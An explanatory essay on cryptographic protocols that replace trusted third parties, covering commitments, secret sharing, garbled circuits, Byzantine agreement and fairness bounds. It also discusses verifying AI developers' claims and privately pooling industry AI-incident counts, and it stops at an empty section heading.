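# Replacing trusted third parties with cryptographic protocols, and what this teaches about overseeing AI

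## What a trusted third party does, and what it means to replace one

A trusted third party is someone outside a transaction whose misbehaviour or failure would break its security. Escrow agents hold a buyer's money until the goods arrive, notaries vouch for signatures, and auctioneers open sealed bids. Since about 1980, cryptographers have designed protocols that do part of this work. These are fixed sets of rules for exchanging messages, designed to keep their guarantees even when some participants cheat.

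An early example, *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981), describes a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and want to toss a coin to decide who gets the car. Bob won't let Alice toss it and report the result over the telephone, because she could falsely say he had lost. Ordinarily, a mutual friend would toss the coin and tell them both the result, which works as long as the friend is honest and neither Alice nor Bob has influenced the friend beforehand. Blum's protocol replaces the friend with a few messages between Alice and Bob, and neither can influence the outcome without solving a mathematical problem that Blum assumed was too hard to solve.

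### The cost of assuming an honest intermediary

Most systems keep the trusted third party. In *Trusted Third Parties are Security Holes* (2001), Nick Szabo, a computer scientist who had worked on building one, argued that a designer who writes a trusted third party into a protocol creates a security hole. He reasoned that assuming a party is honest does not make it honest. Someone still has to close the hole, usually with traditional methods: vetted staff, internal controls, auditors and lawyers.

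Designers usually leave out the cost of running a trusted third party. They count messages and computing time, which get cheaper every year, while someone else pays for the institution. Szabo's main example was the certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for which cryptographic key belongs to which website. Verisign, the best known, was charging several hundred dollars for a certificate, while the encryption software itself cost users a few dollars. The non-profit Let's Encrypt has issued certificates free since 2015, but users are still exposed if an authority vouches for the wrong key.

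Szabo's remedy starts by replacing the word "trusts" with "is vulnerable to". The designer then lists every party to which the protocol is vulnerable, writes down what the protocol needs from each, and estimates what that will cost before choosing any cryptography. Some parties will remain on the list because, as Szabo conceded, "no protocol is fully free of such assumptions". Designers more often replace a complicated intermediary with mathematics and a simple one than remove intermediaries entirely. Sometimes it is better to accept a small vulnerability. SSH, a tool for logging in to distant computers, exposes its users to an impostor when they first exchange keys, but Szabo knew of no case in which anyone had used that gap to spy on them. Szabo granted that established intermediaries such as Visa are valuable, and was concerned with new institutions that a protocol needs and nobody has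 yet tested.

### The jobs an intermediary does

A trusted third party usually does several jobs at once, and the same tools cannot replace all of them. For example, an auctioneer who sells a painting by sealed bids must correctly work out which bid is highest, keep the losing bids secret, deliver the result to every bidder, and keep a dated record of the bids in case somebody disputes the sale. Before any of this, she must judge whether the painting is genuine.

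Cryptographers can replace a third party's computing, secrecy and delivery with secure multiparty computation, a protocol by which several parties compute a result from their private inputs and learn nothing else. Other tools handle record-keeping. Judgement is harder to replace. Szabo (1997) pointed out in *The God Protocols* that a protocol does only what its algorithm and inputs specify, so it cannot replace people who supply insight or knowledge that a computer cannot, such as a lawyer who advises on how to draft a contract.

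Computers can do much more than they could in 1997. For example, software can now give an opinion on a draft contract, and in principle two parties could run that software inside a protocol. They would then know that the agreed program had produced the opinion, but not whether the opinion was good.

### The ideal helper as a standard

To judge whether a protocol has really replaced the auctioneer, the bidders could list the properties they want. Lindell (2021), in *Secure Multiparty Computation*, gives five: privacy, correctness, independence of inputs, guaranteed delivery of the output, and fairness (the guarantee that if any party learns the result, every honest party does). Independence of inputs is easy to overlook. With some encryption schemes, a bidder can take a rival's encrypted bid of $100 and turn it into a valid encrypted bid of $101 without learning the number. This makes the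 auction worthless even though no secret has leaked. A handwritten list may omit some other property of this kind, so cryptographers do not define security by a list.

They use a thought experiment instead. In an ideal world, each party privately sends an input to an incorruptible helper, who computes the result and returns to each party its output, and nothing else happens. In the real world, the parties have no helper and can only exchange messages, and an attacker controls some of the parties. The protocol is secure if, for every attacker on the real protocol, some attacker in the ideal world can achieve the same effect. This means that the inputs and outputs of all the parties, together with whatever the attacker ends up with, have essentially the same probability distribution in both worlds. An attacker in the ideal world can do very little beyond choosing the inputs of the parties he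 controls, so the same is true of an attacker on a secure protocol. A protocol that allows the $101 bid fails this test, because in the ideal world every bid reaches the helper before anyone has seen anything to copy.

The definition is useful to people who know no cryptography because it lets an engineer analyse a larger system as though the helper existed. The cryptographer Ran Canetti proved that a protocol which meets the definition can replace the helper inside such a system, though it has to meet a stricter definition if other protocols run at the same time. Designers sometimes accept a weaker definition, most often by giving up fairness.

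A protocol that meets the full standard still has the limits of the helper it replaces. Suppose two people want to know which of them earns more. Either could give the helper a false salary, and the protocol doesn't prevent this either. If they ask instead for the average of their salaries, each can work out exactly what the other earns, although the computation itself leaked nothing. Lindell notes that people often misunderstand both points. To deal with false inputs, the parties can accept only figures that carry, say, an employer's signature, and check the signature inside the protocol. This may slow the protocol considerably, and it makes the parties, in Szabo's vocabulary, vulnerable to the employer.

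A claim of security also has to state what kind of attacker it covers. A semi-honest participant follows the rules but studies every message to learn about other people's inputs. A malicious participant may break the rules in any way, for instance by sending false messages or stopping halfway. A protocol that is secure only against semi-honest participants prevents accidental leaks, but Lindell considers this often insufficient today. A covert attacker, an intermediate model, may cheat successfully, but the protocol will catch the cheating with a known probability. This model suits settings where cheats would lose more by being caught than they could gain by cheating. Some protocols also assume that the attacker picked his accomplices before the start, while others allow for a hacker who breaks into machines as the protocol runs.

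### Hashes, commitments, signatures and Merkle trees

A hash function turns a message of practically any length into a short string of fixed length, called a digest. The *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), from the US standards agency NIST, includes the widely used SHA-256, which produces 256-bit digests. In hexadecimal, the SHA-256 digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A secure hash function makes it infeasible to work back from a digest to a message, or to find two messages with the same digest. Anyone who holds a file's digest can therefore check later that the file is unchanged.

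A commitment is a short value that binds its maker to some data without revealing the data. Alice can make one by writing "heads" followed by a long random number and sending Bob a cryptographic hash of that text. Bob calls heads or tails. Alice then reveals the text, and Bob checks that it has the same hash. She cannot switch to "tails" because she would need to find a second text with that hash, which is computationally infeasible. The random number prevents Bob from learning her choice early by hashing both words and comparing.

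Blum's own version used arithmetic, shown here with small numbers. Bob multiplies two secret primes, say 3 and 7, and sends Alice the product, 21. Alice secretly picks 5, squares it, divides by 21 and sends Bob the remainder, 4. The only numbers below 21 that give this remainder are 2, 5, 16 and 19. A quick calculation called the Jacobi symbol yields +1 for 5 and 16 and −1 for 2 and 19. Bob guesses the symbol of Alice's number, with an even chance of being right. Alice then reveals the 5.

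To cheat, she would have to claim that she had picked 2 or 19. But anyone who knows both 5 and 2 can find Bob's primes, since 5 - 2 = 3 and 5 + 2 = 7. Cheating is therefore as hard as factoring Bob's number. Blum proposed using a 160-digit number, assuming that 1,000 Cray-1 supercomputers could not factor a typical number of that length in five years. Mathematicians have since factored longer numbers, so a modern version would need a larger one.

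Blum's couple also sign the important messages. A digital signature is a tag that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If Alice loses and hangs up, Bob can take her signed message to a judge, who will make her finish the protocol. Blum's scheme therefore still needs a referee, but only for disputes, and the judge's work is so mechanical that Blum suggests thinking of the judge as a computer.

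A signature shows who made a statement but not whether it is true. Haber and Stornetta (1991) ran into this problem in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* when they looked for a digital counterpart to the notary who stamps an inventor's notebook. A time-stamping service can sign a document's digest and the date without seeing or storing the document, but it can also sign a false date to help a client.

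Their solution links the certificates by including in each one information from the certificate before it, partly in hashed form. The service cannot back-date a document, because other customers already hold the certificates that would have to follow it. It cannot post-date one either, because it would need digests that have not yet arrived. It can still fabricate a whole chain, longer than even the most suspicious challenger would check. The company Surety has used the method since 1995, and according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020), its current hash has appeared in the *New York Times*, so a forger would have to explain why a fabricated chain doesn't match the printed copies.

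Haber and Stornetta also described a scheme with no central service. A public formula converts the document's digest into a list of other users, each of whom must sign and date the digest. If half of all users were corrupt and the list had 50 names, a forger would have to try about 2<sup>50</sup> digests, or a million billion, to get a list made up entirely of accomplices. Much of the later work on replacing intermediaries also either constrains a central party so that cheating becomes infeasible or visible, or spreads the trust over many parties.

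Printing a hash for every document would soon fill the newspaper. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) solved this with a tree of hashes, called a Merkle tree after its inventor, Ralph Merkle. Take four documents, A, B, C and D. The service hashes each one, then hashes the digests of A and B together, does the same for C and D, and hashes those two results into a single root. The newspaper prints only the root. To show that C was among the four, its owner produces C, the digest of D and the joint digest of A and B, and anyone can recompute the root and compare it with the printed one. The proof grows slowly with the number of documents. Proving that one document was among a million takes 20 digests, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

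All of these tools assume that some computation is infeasible, and for a particular scheme that assumption can be wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reported that the attack recovers the secret key of the smallest test version in under four hours on one 96-core server. The attack did not affect any system in production, but HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Birch (2026) writes in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that HAWK's designers confirmed the weakness and withdrew the scheme from NIST's standardisation process.

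### Developers, auditors and overseers of AI

An AI developer trains a model and often also runs it. Outsiders mostly take the developer's word for what went into the model, how it did in internal tests, and whether the model answering their questions is the one the developer tested.

In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said that unreleased models had found the cryptographic weaknesses behind a recent warning from the US National Security Agency. The companies will not publish their methods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). They also have not disclosed which algorithms are affected, though they say that NIST's standards for resisting quantum computers are not among them (CircleID, *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Cryptographic Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing*). The agency's warning makes the companies' account somewhat more credible,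 but an engineer who has to decide what to replace, and how fast, cannot check it.

An auditor examines the developer's claims from outside, often with access that the public lacks. Outsiders trust the auditor to have seen the real model and complete records, tested competently, and reported the findings impartially. Financial auditors have long relied on dividing up duties so that no single person can commit fraud. Szabo's *Distributing Authorities and Verifying Their Claims* proposes that a firm also publish running cryptographic hashes of its transactions as it completes them, so that it cannot rewrite them afterwards. A firm could still record a transaction falsely when it happens, and a developer could likewise record a false test result.

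An overseer watches the model and can stop or correct it. The overseer may be an employee who approves an AI agent's actions, a second model that screens them, or a public authority. Outsiders trust that the overseer sees everything relevant, that an order to stop takes effect, and that the overseer will recognise a dangerous action.

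## Secure multiparty computation: joint results from private inputs

In secure multiparty computation, the parties do the work of a trusted third party themselves. Most protocols start by splitting each input into random-looking pieces, called shares, and giving them to different computers, so that no single computer can learn the input from its share. The computers then calculate with the shares and reassemble only the result.

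### Adding with secret shares

Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, want to know how many of their patients in total caught an infection during surgery last year, but none will disclose its own count. The counts are 12, 7 and 20. The hospitals agree on a prime number larger than any possible total, here 101, and do all their arithmetic modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101.

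To split its count of 12, Hospital A picks two random numbers from 0 to 100, say 45 and 80. It then chooses a third number from the same range so that the sum of all three leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 101. Here the third number is 89, because 45 + 80 + 89 = 214, which is 2 × 101 + 12. Hospital A keeps the 45, sends the 80 to B and sends the 89 to C. The other two hospitals split their counts in the same way.

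| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's count | 45 | 80 | 89 | 12 |
| B's count | 30 | 61 | 17 | 7 |
| C's count | 98 | 5 | 18 | 20 |
| Column total | 72 | 45 | 23 | 39 |

Each hospital adds up its own column and announces the total. The three column totals come to 140, which leaves 39, the correct answer.

Hospital B has seen only one share of A's count, the number 80, and it was equally likely to see 80 whatever the count was. Even someone who held two of A's three shares would learn nothing about the count, since every possible count is consistent with exactly one value of the missing share. Unlike Blum's coin toss, this secrecy doesn't depend on any mathematical problem being hard, although the hospitals need private channels to send the shares.

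Once the total is known, B and C could still pool their counts to work out A's, just as two people who learn their average salary can each work out the other's.

### Multiplying is harder

To add two secrets, each computer adds the shares it already has, but to multiply them, the computers have to exchange messages. If x and y are each split into three shares, their product is (x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> + x<sub>3</sub>)(y<sub>1</sub> + y<sub>2</sub> + y<sub>3</sub>), which expands into nine terms. The first computer can work out x<sub>1</sub>y<sub>1</sub> alone, but x<sub>1</sub>y<sub>2</sub> combines its share with one that the second computer holds, and neither may reveal its share to the other.

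One solution uses a different way of splitting secrets, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. To share the number 5 among three servers, its owner picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line 5 + 3x. The servers receive the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Any two servers can reconstruct the line and read off its height at x = 0, which is the secret. A single server's point reveals nothing about the secret, because a line through that point could have any height at x = 0.

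Suppose the servers also hold 6, 8 and 10, which are shares of 4 from the line 4 + 2x. Each server multiplies its two shares, which gives 48, 88 and 140 (39 modulo 101). These products lie on the curve (5 + 3x)(4 + 2x), whose height at zero is 5 × 4 = 20. The curve is a parabola, so it takes three points to determine it instead of the two needed for a line. Another multiplication would produce a curve that takes more than three points to determine, so three servers would be too few.

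The servers therefore convert the parabola back into a line. A parabola's height at zero is three times its height at the first point, minus three times its height at the second, plus its height at the third. If the servers applied this formula to the products directly, they would reveal the answer. Instead, each server splits its product into pieces using a fresh random line and sends one piece to each server. Every server then applies the formula to the pieces it has received. The servers end up with shares of 20 on a new random line, which they can use in the next step. Each multiplication takes one round of messages, though multiplications that don't depend on each other can share a round. The method also needs most of the servers to be honest, since any two of the three could read everything by combining their shares.

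Donald Beaver, another cryptographer, proposed in 1991 to do most of the work before the inputs exist. The servers first obtain shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product c. Nobody knows these numbers, but say they are 9, 30 and 270. To multiply the secrets x = 5 and y = 4, the servers publish the differences x − a = −4 and y − b = −26. These tell an observer nothing, because a and b are random. The product is then

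xy = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b),

or 270 − 120 − 234 + 104 = 20. On the right-hand side, the servers only ever multiply a secret by a published number, and each can do that to its own share without help. A triple like this works only once, because using it again would reveal the difference between two secrets. Somebody also has to make the triples. The servers can do so with slower cryptography, or they can buy them from a dealer who never sees the inputs, in which case they have acquired a new third party to worry about.

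Addition and multiplication are enough, because a circuit of those two operations can carry out any computation that ends within a fixed number of steps. In 1987 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson proved that a group can compute any computable function in this way, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard. A year later two teams (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson, and Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård) proved it without that assumption for groups with private channels and enough honest members. The circuits can be large, because they have to carry out every branch of a computation. An ordinary program skips the steps it doesn't need, but skipping them here would reveal something about the data.

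### Two parties: garbled circuits and oblivious transfer

Shamir's method needs an honest majority, so it can't help two people who distrust each other. Andrew Yao posed their problem in 1982 with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their wealth. His general solution is the garbled circuit, which he presented in talks during the 1980s.

To keep the example small, we represent each fortune as a single bit, 1 if it is above $10 million and 0 if it isn't. Alice and Bob want to know whether her fortune is above $10 million and his is not. That takes one logic gate, which outputs 1 only when Alice's bit is 1 and Bob's is 0.

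Alice picks six random keys, two each for her input, Bob's input and the output. In each pair, one key stands for 0 and the other for 1. For each of the four possible combinations of inputs, she encrypts the correct output key so that only someone with both matching input keys can open it. She shuffles the four encrypted entries and sends them to Bob, along with the key for her actual input bit. The key is a random string, so Bob can't tell which bit it stands for.

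Bob still needs the key for his own bit. If he asked for it, Alice would learn the bit. If she sent him both keys, he could open two entries, see whether his bit changed the output, and so work out hers. They avoid both problems with oblivious transfer, a protocol in which Bob receives one of two messages and Alice doesn't learn which. In a simple version, Bob sends Alice two public keys but knows the secret key for only one, because the other is a random string that looks like a public key. Alice encrypts one message under each, and Bob can decrypt only one. A malicious Bob could generate two working keys, so protocols designed to prevent cheating add further checks.

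Bob can now open exactly one of the four entries. It contains an output key, and Alice tells him which bit the key represents. In a larger circuit, that key would serve as an input key for the next gate, and Bob would evaluate the gates without learning which bit any intermediate key represented. A circuit that compares two 32-bit fortunes needs a few dozen gates.

Alice and Bob exchange only a few messages however deep the circuit is, whereas servers that use secret shares need a new round of messages for each layer of multiplications. But Alice has to send encrypted entries for a large fraction of the gates, and she has to garble the circuit again for each computation.

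### Sugar beet, wages and browsers

For two decades hardly anyone used these methods outside research. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live?* describes what Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues believe was the first large-scale application, an auction they built for Danish sugar beet farmers and ran on 14 January 2008. The EU had cut its support for beet, and the industry needed to move production contracts to the farmers who could use them most profitably. Danisco, the only company in Denmark that processed beet, was the obvious auctioneer, but bids reveal a farmer's finances and productivity, and Danisco could have used them when it next renegotiated prices. The farmers couldn't exclude Danisco either, since it administered the contracts and held some of them as security for debts. Hiring a consultancy to run the auction would have been very expensive, and the farmers and Danisco would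 still have had to agree on its security policy.

Three servers did the auctioneer's job, one run by Danisco, one by the growers' association DKS and one by the research project. The 1,229 bidders could state how much they would buy or sell at each of 4,000 prices, about 9 million numbers in total. The servers used Shamir shares of the bids to add up supply and demand. They compared the two at the middle price, discarded half the price range and repeated the process on the remaining half. After about 12 comparisons they had the price at which supply met demand, and the bidders traded about 25,000 tonnes of production rights.

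Any two of the servers could have pooled their shares and read the bids. Farmers could expect their own association not to help Danisco, but they also had to rely on the researchers not to. According to Bogetoft and colleagues, none of the three operators seriously suspected the others of attacking the system, so semi-honest security was enough. The operators also liked being unable to see the bids, because none of them wanted to be responsible for storing the data. In a survey of the bidders, 78% agreed that keeping bids confidential was important.

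Secure multiparty computation allowed a stalled study of gender and racial pay gaps in Boston to go ahead. The Boston Women's Workforce Council wanted payroll figures from local employers, but the employers feared legal and commercial trouble if they shared them, and the intermediaries the organisers approached feared lawsuits too (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024, *PETs in Practice*). Boston University offered to run a protocol instead. Each employer adds huge random numbers to its pay totals, then sends the disguised totals to the university and the random numbers to an independent party. That party sends the university only the sum of the random numbers, which the university subtracts from the sum of the disguised totals to get the combined pay figures. An early report covered 112,600 employees (Brown, *Tackling the Wage Gap with Code*).

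The university and the council could have recovered an employer's figures by colluding. Himmelsbach and colleagues say that employers relied on the reputations of both and on the liability each would face. The project took two years to launch, and most of the effort went into explaining it to employers. The computation needed few resources. Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps* reports that Massachusetts has since chosen the university to extend the system to the whole state. A new law requires employers with 100 or more staff to submit wage data.

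The third example, Firefox, is much larger. In October 2023 Mozilla announced that the browser would report some usage statistics in two shares. One share goes to Mozilla and the other to Divvi Up, a service of ISRG, the non-profit that also runs Let's Encrypt (Pitman, 2023, *Divvi Up is providing privacy-preserving metrics for Firefox*). Each operator adds up its shares, and Mozilla combines the two sums. Since Mozilla is both the customer and one of the operators, a user's privacy depends on Divvi Up refusing to give it the individual shares. Mozilla's *Built for Privacy* (2023) argues that ISRG has staked an excellent reputation on this and would have a strong incentive to refuse such a request. ISRG had already processed over 12 billion measurements in this way for Covid-19 exposure apps.

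*Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) introduced the scheme behind both services. It keeps each user's data private as long as at least one server is honest, but a single dishonest server can corrupt the totals.

### Rounds, bandwidth and time

Computing sums from private inputs adds modest overhead. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh used five servers around the world and measured a 5.7-fold slowdown compared with collecting the data openly. For a survey of 434 yes-or-no questions, a user's device needed 26 milliseconds of computing, and the servers needed under 2 milliseconds per response.

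Comparisons take more work because the servers have to operate on the individual bits of a number that they hold only in shares. The Danish team needed just under 20 rounds of messages to compare two 32-bit numbers, and under 10 with a further trick, while an earlier method took more than 100. The number of rounds hardly matters between laptops in one room, but between continents, where a message and its reply can take a tenth of a second, 20 rounds would add about two seconds to each comparison. Extra parties also slow the computation. *Federated Inference* (2026) reports that, in tests on small neural networks, going from two to five parties raised the running time from under a second to several seconds, excluding network delay.

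Large language models are close to a worst case for multiparty computation. The protocol would let a user get an answer without showing the developer the prompt, and without the developer handing over the model weights. But a model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes billions of multiplications plus many steps that are neither addition nor multiplication, such as turning a list of scores into proportions. Multiplications take up most of the running time on ordinary hardware, but under encryption the other steps usually do, because they require many rounds of communication and a lot of data sent between the parties.

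Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, gathered the published results of 62 systems and projected some of them to larger models. Three systems that use multiparty computation show the range:

| System | Computers | Time per token, 7–13 billion parameters | Traffic per token, same models | Projected time per token, 70 billion parameters |
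|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma (2024) | Two, plus a dealer | 23–38 seconds | 12–19 GB | About 2 minutes |
| PUMA (2023) | Three | 164 seconds | 2.1 GB | About 27 minutes |
| BumbleBee (2025) | Two | 832 seconds | 5.6 GB | About 2.3 hours |

An ordinary server produces a token from a 70-billion-parameter model in tens of milliseconds, so the private versions are between a thousand and several hundred thousand times slower. At BumbleBee's published speed, a 500-token answer would take nearly five days.

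The three systems can't be ranked from these rows because they ran on different hardware, and Sigma's times leave out the 255 to 419 GB of random material that its dealer must prepare and deliver for every query. Das and colleagues found that only one of 1,891 possible pairs of systems had directly comparable published results. The figures also don't include protection against participants who break the rules, which only 4 of the 62 systems offered.

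The protocols are improving. In a test reported in *FuseFSS* (2026), with one recent Nvidia graphics processor for each of the two parties, a new protocol processed 128 tokens in 3.0 seconds, compared with 4.0 for Sigma. The model was BERT-large, which has about a third of a billion parameters and processes text but doesn't generate it. The new protocol still needed about 37 GB of prepared material for each run. Model size is another obstacle. Among the systems that Das and colleagues audited, the largest model that ran under full cryptographic protection and used all its parameters for every token has 13 billion parameters, and that maximum hasn't risen since 2024. CryptoMoE, a newer system, runs a model with 16.4 billion parameters but uses only about 2.8 billion for each token. The largest ordinary models have more than a trillion. Faster processors alone won't close this gap, because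 at 70 billion parameters the traffic for one token would occupy a 100-megabit connection for 24 minutes or more.

### An industry total for AI developers

Rival AI developers could already use the less computationally demanding forms of secure multiparty computation to combine data on their systems' failures. Each developer has detailed logs of its own failures, but nobody can see the pattern across the industry, and developers have privacy and reputational reasons not to report them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, calls anonymising and aggregating such data "an eminently solvable engineering problem". *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists privacy-preserving ways to share incidents among projects that would help.

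Say that three developers had 12, 7 and 20 serious incidents last quarter. They can run the hospitals' protocol, exchange a few bytes and learn that the total is 39. They could calculate their total computing power the same way. Each developer can run its own server, so they need no outside operator. However, any of them could block the result by withholding its last message.

The engineering is easy, but the developers would first have to agree on what counts as a serious incident, or the total will mean little. They would also need to take care that a series of totals doesn't reveal one developer's figure. If a fourth developer joined and the group recomputed the same quarter, the difference between the two totals would be the newcomer's figure. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026), the draft internet standard for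 systems like Firefox's, deals with this by letting the collector obtain each batch of data only once and by setting a minimum batch size. A minimum size gives little protection in an industry with a handful of leading firms, so they might prefer to compute something coarser, such as whether the total has risen since last quarter.

The harder problem is that a developer can lie about its input. Suppose the third developer, C, had 20 incidents but enters 2. In the hospitals' table, C sent out the shares 98 and 5 and kept 18. To enter 2, it can send out the same 98 and 5 and keep 0. The other two developers receive the same shares either way, but C's column total falls from 23 to 5, and the group's result from 39 to 21. No check on the messages can expose the lie, because an honest developer with 2 incidents could have sent the same ones. C can also add the missing 18 back to the result, which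 makes it the only developer that knows the true total.

The servers can catch some bad inputs. In the Firefox scheme, each browser attaches a proof that its number lies within an agreed range, and the servers can check the proof without seeing the number. This would stop a developer from entering −500 to cancel out everyone else's incidents, but it wouldn't stop C, because 2 is a plausible count. Geoghegan and colleagues separate validity from correctness for this reason. If a user spent 30 seconds on a task and reports 60, the report is valid but wrong, and their protocol isn't designed to detect the error.

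To catch C, the others need evidence from outside the protocol. They could accept only figures that someone else has signed, but a signature doesn't make a figure true. Outsiders such as chip suppliers and electricity companies could provide evidence about computing power, but many safety incidents leave no trace outside the developer's own logs. Each developer could publish a commitment to the figure it enters, so that an auditor could later compare the figure with those logs, but the auditor would have to trust that the logs were complete.

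## How many participants may cheat, and why fairness can fail

Every protocol has a corruption threshold, the number of participants that may cheat before its guarantees fail. The threshold for keeping secrets can differ from the threshold for delivering a result. In the Danish beet auction, any two of the three server operators could together have read the bids. If AI developers used a protocol to compute an industry total, a single developer could block the result by withholding its last message.

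### The main thresholds

Researchers worked out the main thresholds in the 1980s. In the table below, the three rows for malicious participants follow Goldwasser and Lindell's summary in *Secure Multi-Party Computation without Agreement* (2005), and the semi-honest row follows *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-Party Computation*.

| Corrupt participants | Most cheats in a group of 10 | What honest participants can count on | Assumptions |
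|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half, all semi-honest | 4 | Privacy, a correct result, fairness and delivery | Private channels |
| Fewer than a third, malicious | 3 | Privacy, a correct result, fairness and delivery | Private channels |
| Fewer than half, malicious | 4 | The same, with a tiny chance of error | Private channels and a broadcast channel |
| Half or more, malicious | 9 | Privacy, and a correct result if one arrives | A broadcast channel and hard mathematical problems |

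The results in the first three rows hold no matter how much computing power the attacker has. A broadcast channel guarantees that every participant receives the same message. All the rows assume that messages arrive within a known time, so participants can tell when someone has gone silent.

The limit of one half comes from a conflict between keeping the inputs secret and finishing the computation when servers quit. Suppose five servers hold shares of everyone's inputs, and any three of them can reconstruct the data. If two servers quit, the other three can rebuild what the quitters held and finish the computation for them. But three corrupt servers could read everything at the start. The designer could require all five shares, so that even four corrupt servers learn nothing, but then any one server could stop the computation by quitting. The number of shares needed must be larger than the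 corrupt group and no larger than the honest group, which is possible only if most of the servers are honest.

### Three generals and the one-third limit

The limit of one third comes from a problem about agreement. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes a commander who sends two lieutenants an order to attack or retreat. The three can communicate only by messenger, and one of them may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow his order.

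Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must attack, because a loyal commander told him to.

Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He tells Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 honestly tells Lieutenant 1 about his order to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has received the same messages as before, so he must again attack. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must follow the order he received and retreat. The two loyal lieutenants therefore act differently, and further messages don't help if the traitor lies consistently. Lamport and colleagues advised readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, and referred them to a rigorous proof.

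The same limit applies to larger groups. If nine generals could reach agreement despite three traitors, then three people could do so despite one traitor by each playing the parts of three generals, because the traitor would control only three of the nine. Three people can't do this, so nine generals can't cope with three traitors either.

Four generals can cope with one traitor. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of his own order and the two reported to him. If the commander is loyal, at least two of the three are correct. If the commander is the traitor, all the lieutenants are loyal, so they all compare the same three orders and make the same decision.

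The one-third limit applies to secure multiparty computation in general, because a method for securely computing every function would have to include the function that gives everyone the commander's order. Some functions are exempt, but coin tossing is not. *Characterization of Secure Multiparty Computation Without Broadcast* (Cohen, Haitner and colleagues, 2018) considers protocols in which all honest participants must get the same result. It proves that without a broadcast channel or trusted set-up, cheats who control a third of the group can choose how the coin lands.

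Digital signatures remove the one-third limit, so loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are. If the commander signs his orders, Lieutenant 2 can't forge one, and a commander who signs two contradictory orders is caught when the lieutenants compare them. But everyone must first have the correct public key for everyone else, so the group may need a certificate authority. Each run also needs its own identifier, or a traitor could reuse an order that the commander signed in another run.

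Goldwasser and Lindell showed that a group without signatures or a broadcast channel can keep its inputs private and its results correct, no matter how many members cheat. However, some honest members may get the result while others get nothing.

### Why quitting can bias a coin toss

Signatures and broadcast do not solve the problem of people who quit. In the coin toss with a hashed commitment, Alice knows the outcome as soon as Bob has called, because she knows what she committed to. If she has lost, she can hang up. If Bob then tosses a coin himself instead, Alice wins three-quarters of the time, since she wins half of the first tosses, and half of the rest on the second toss.

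Cleve proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (1986) that adding rounds can reduce this kind of advantage but never eliminate it. The proof covers any protocol in which Alice and Bob take turns sending messages for a fixed number of rounds, r, and an honest party must end up with heads or tails even if the other quits.

At every point in such a protocol, each participant has a backup result, the one they would announce if the other sent nothing more. Before they exchange any messages, their backups are independent, so if both are fair coin flips, they match half the time. At the end, the backups are the final results, which always match. Each of the 2r messages updates the recipient's backup. The chance of a match therefore rises from 1/2 to 1 in 2r steps, so at least one step must raise it by 1/(4r) or more.

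A protocol with five rounds has ten messages, so at least one of them raises the chance of a match by 5 percentage points or more. Suppose Alice's third message raises it from 70% to 75%. If Alice wants heads, she looks at her own backup before sending that message. If her backup is heads, she sends the message and then quits, which leaves Bob with a new backup that is more likely to match hers. If her backup is tails, she quits without sending the message, which leaves Bob with his old backup, which is less likely to match. If Alice wants tails, she does the opposite.

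To see how much this gains her, call Alice's backup a, Bob's old backup b and his new one b′. Writing H for heads and T for tails, the two versions of Alice succeed with these probabilities:

- wanting heads: P(a = H, b′ = H) + P(a = T, b = H)
- wanting tails: P(a = T, b′ = T) + P(a = H, b = T)

These add up to P(a = b′) + P(a ≠ b), which is 0.75 + 0.30 = 1.05. If neither version of Alice could influence the coin, the sum would be exactly 1. At least one version must therefore succeed at least 52.5% of the time. If the largest jump comes with one of Bob's messages instead, Bob can cheat in the same way.

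For a protocol with r rounds, this argument gives a bias of at least 1/(8r). Cleve's bound is slightly lower, 1/(8r + 2), because his proof also covers protocols whose opening backups are not fair coins. With 100 rounds, a cheater can bias the toss by at least 1/802, or about an eighth of a percentage point. To push the bound below one in a million, Alice and Bob would need about 125,000 rounds. If each round, a message and its reply, took a tenth of a second, one toss would take about three and a half hours.

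Better cryptography can't improve on this bound, because the cheater doesn't have to break the cryptography. She runs the honest program and chooses only when to stop. The theorem also extends to larger groups, because half the participants can collude and act as Alice while the rest act as Bob.

Many other tasks have the same problem. If two people could fairly swap one random bit each, they could combine the bits into a fair coin flip, so a fair swap is impossible too. In *On Fairness in Secure Computation* (2010), Gordon traces the idea to a 1980 argument by Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi about contracts. As two people exchange messages to sign a contract, one of them must be the first to have enough information to produce the other's signature, and that person can then stop sending messages.

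### Ways to limit the damage

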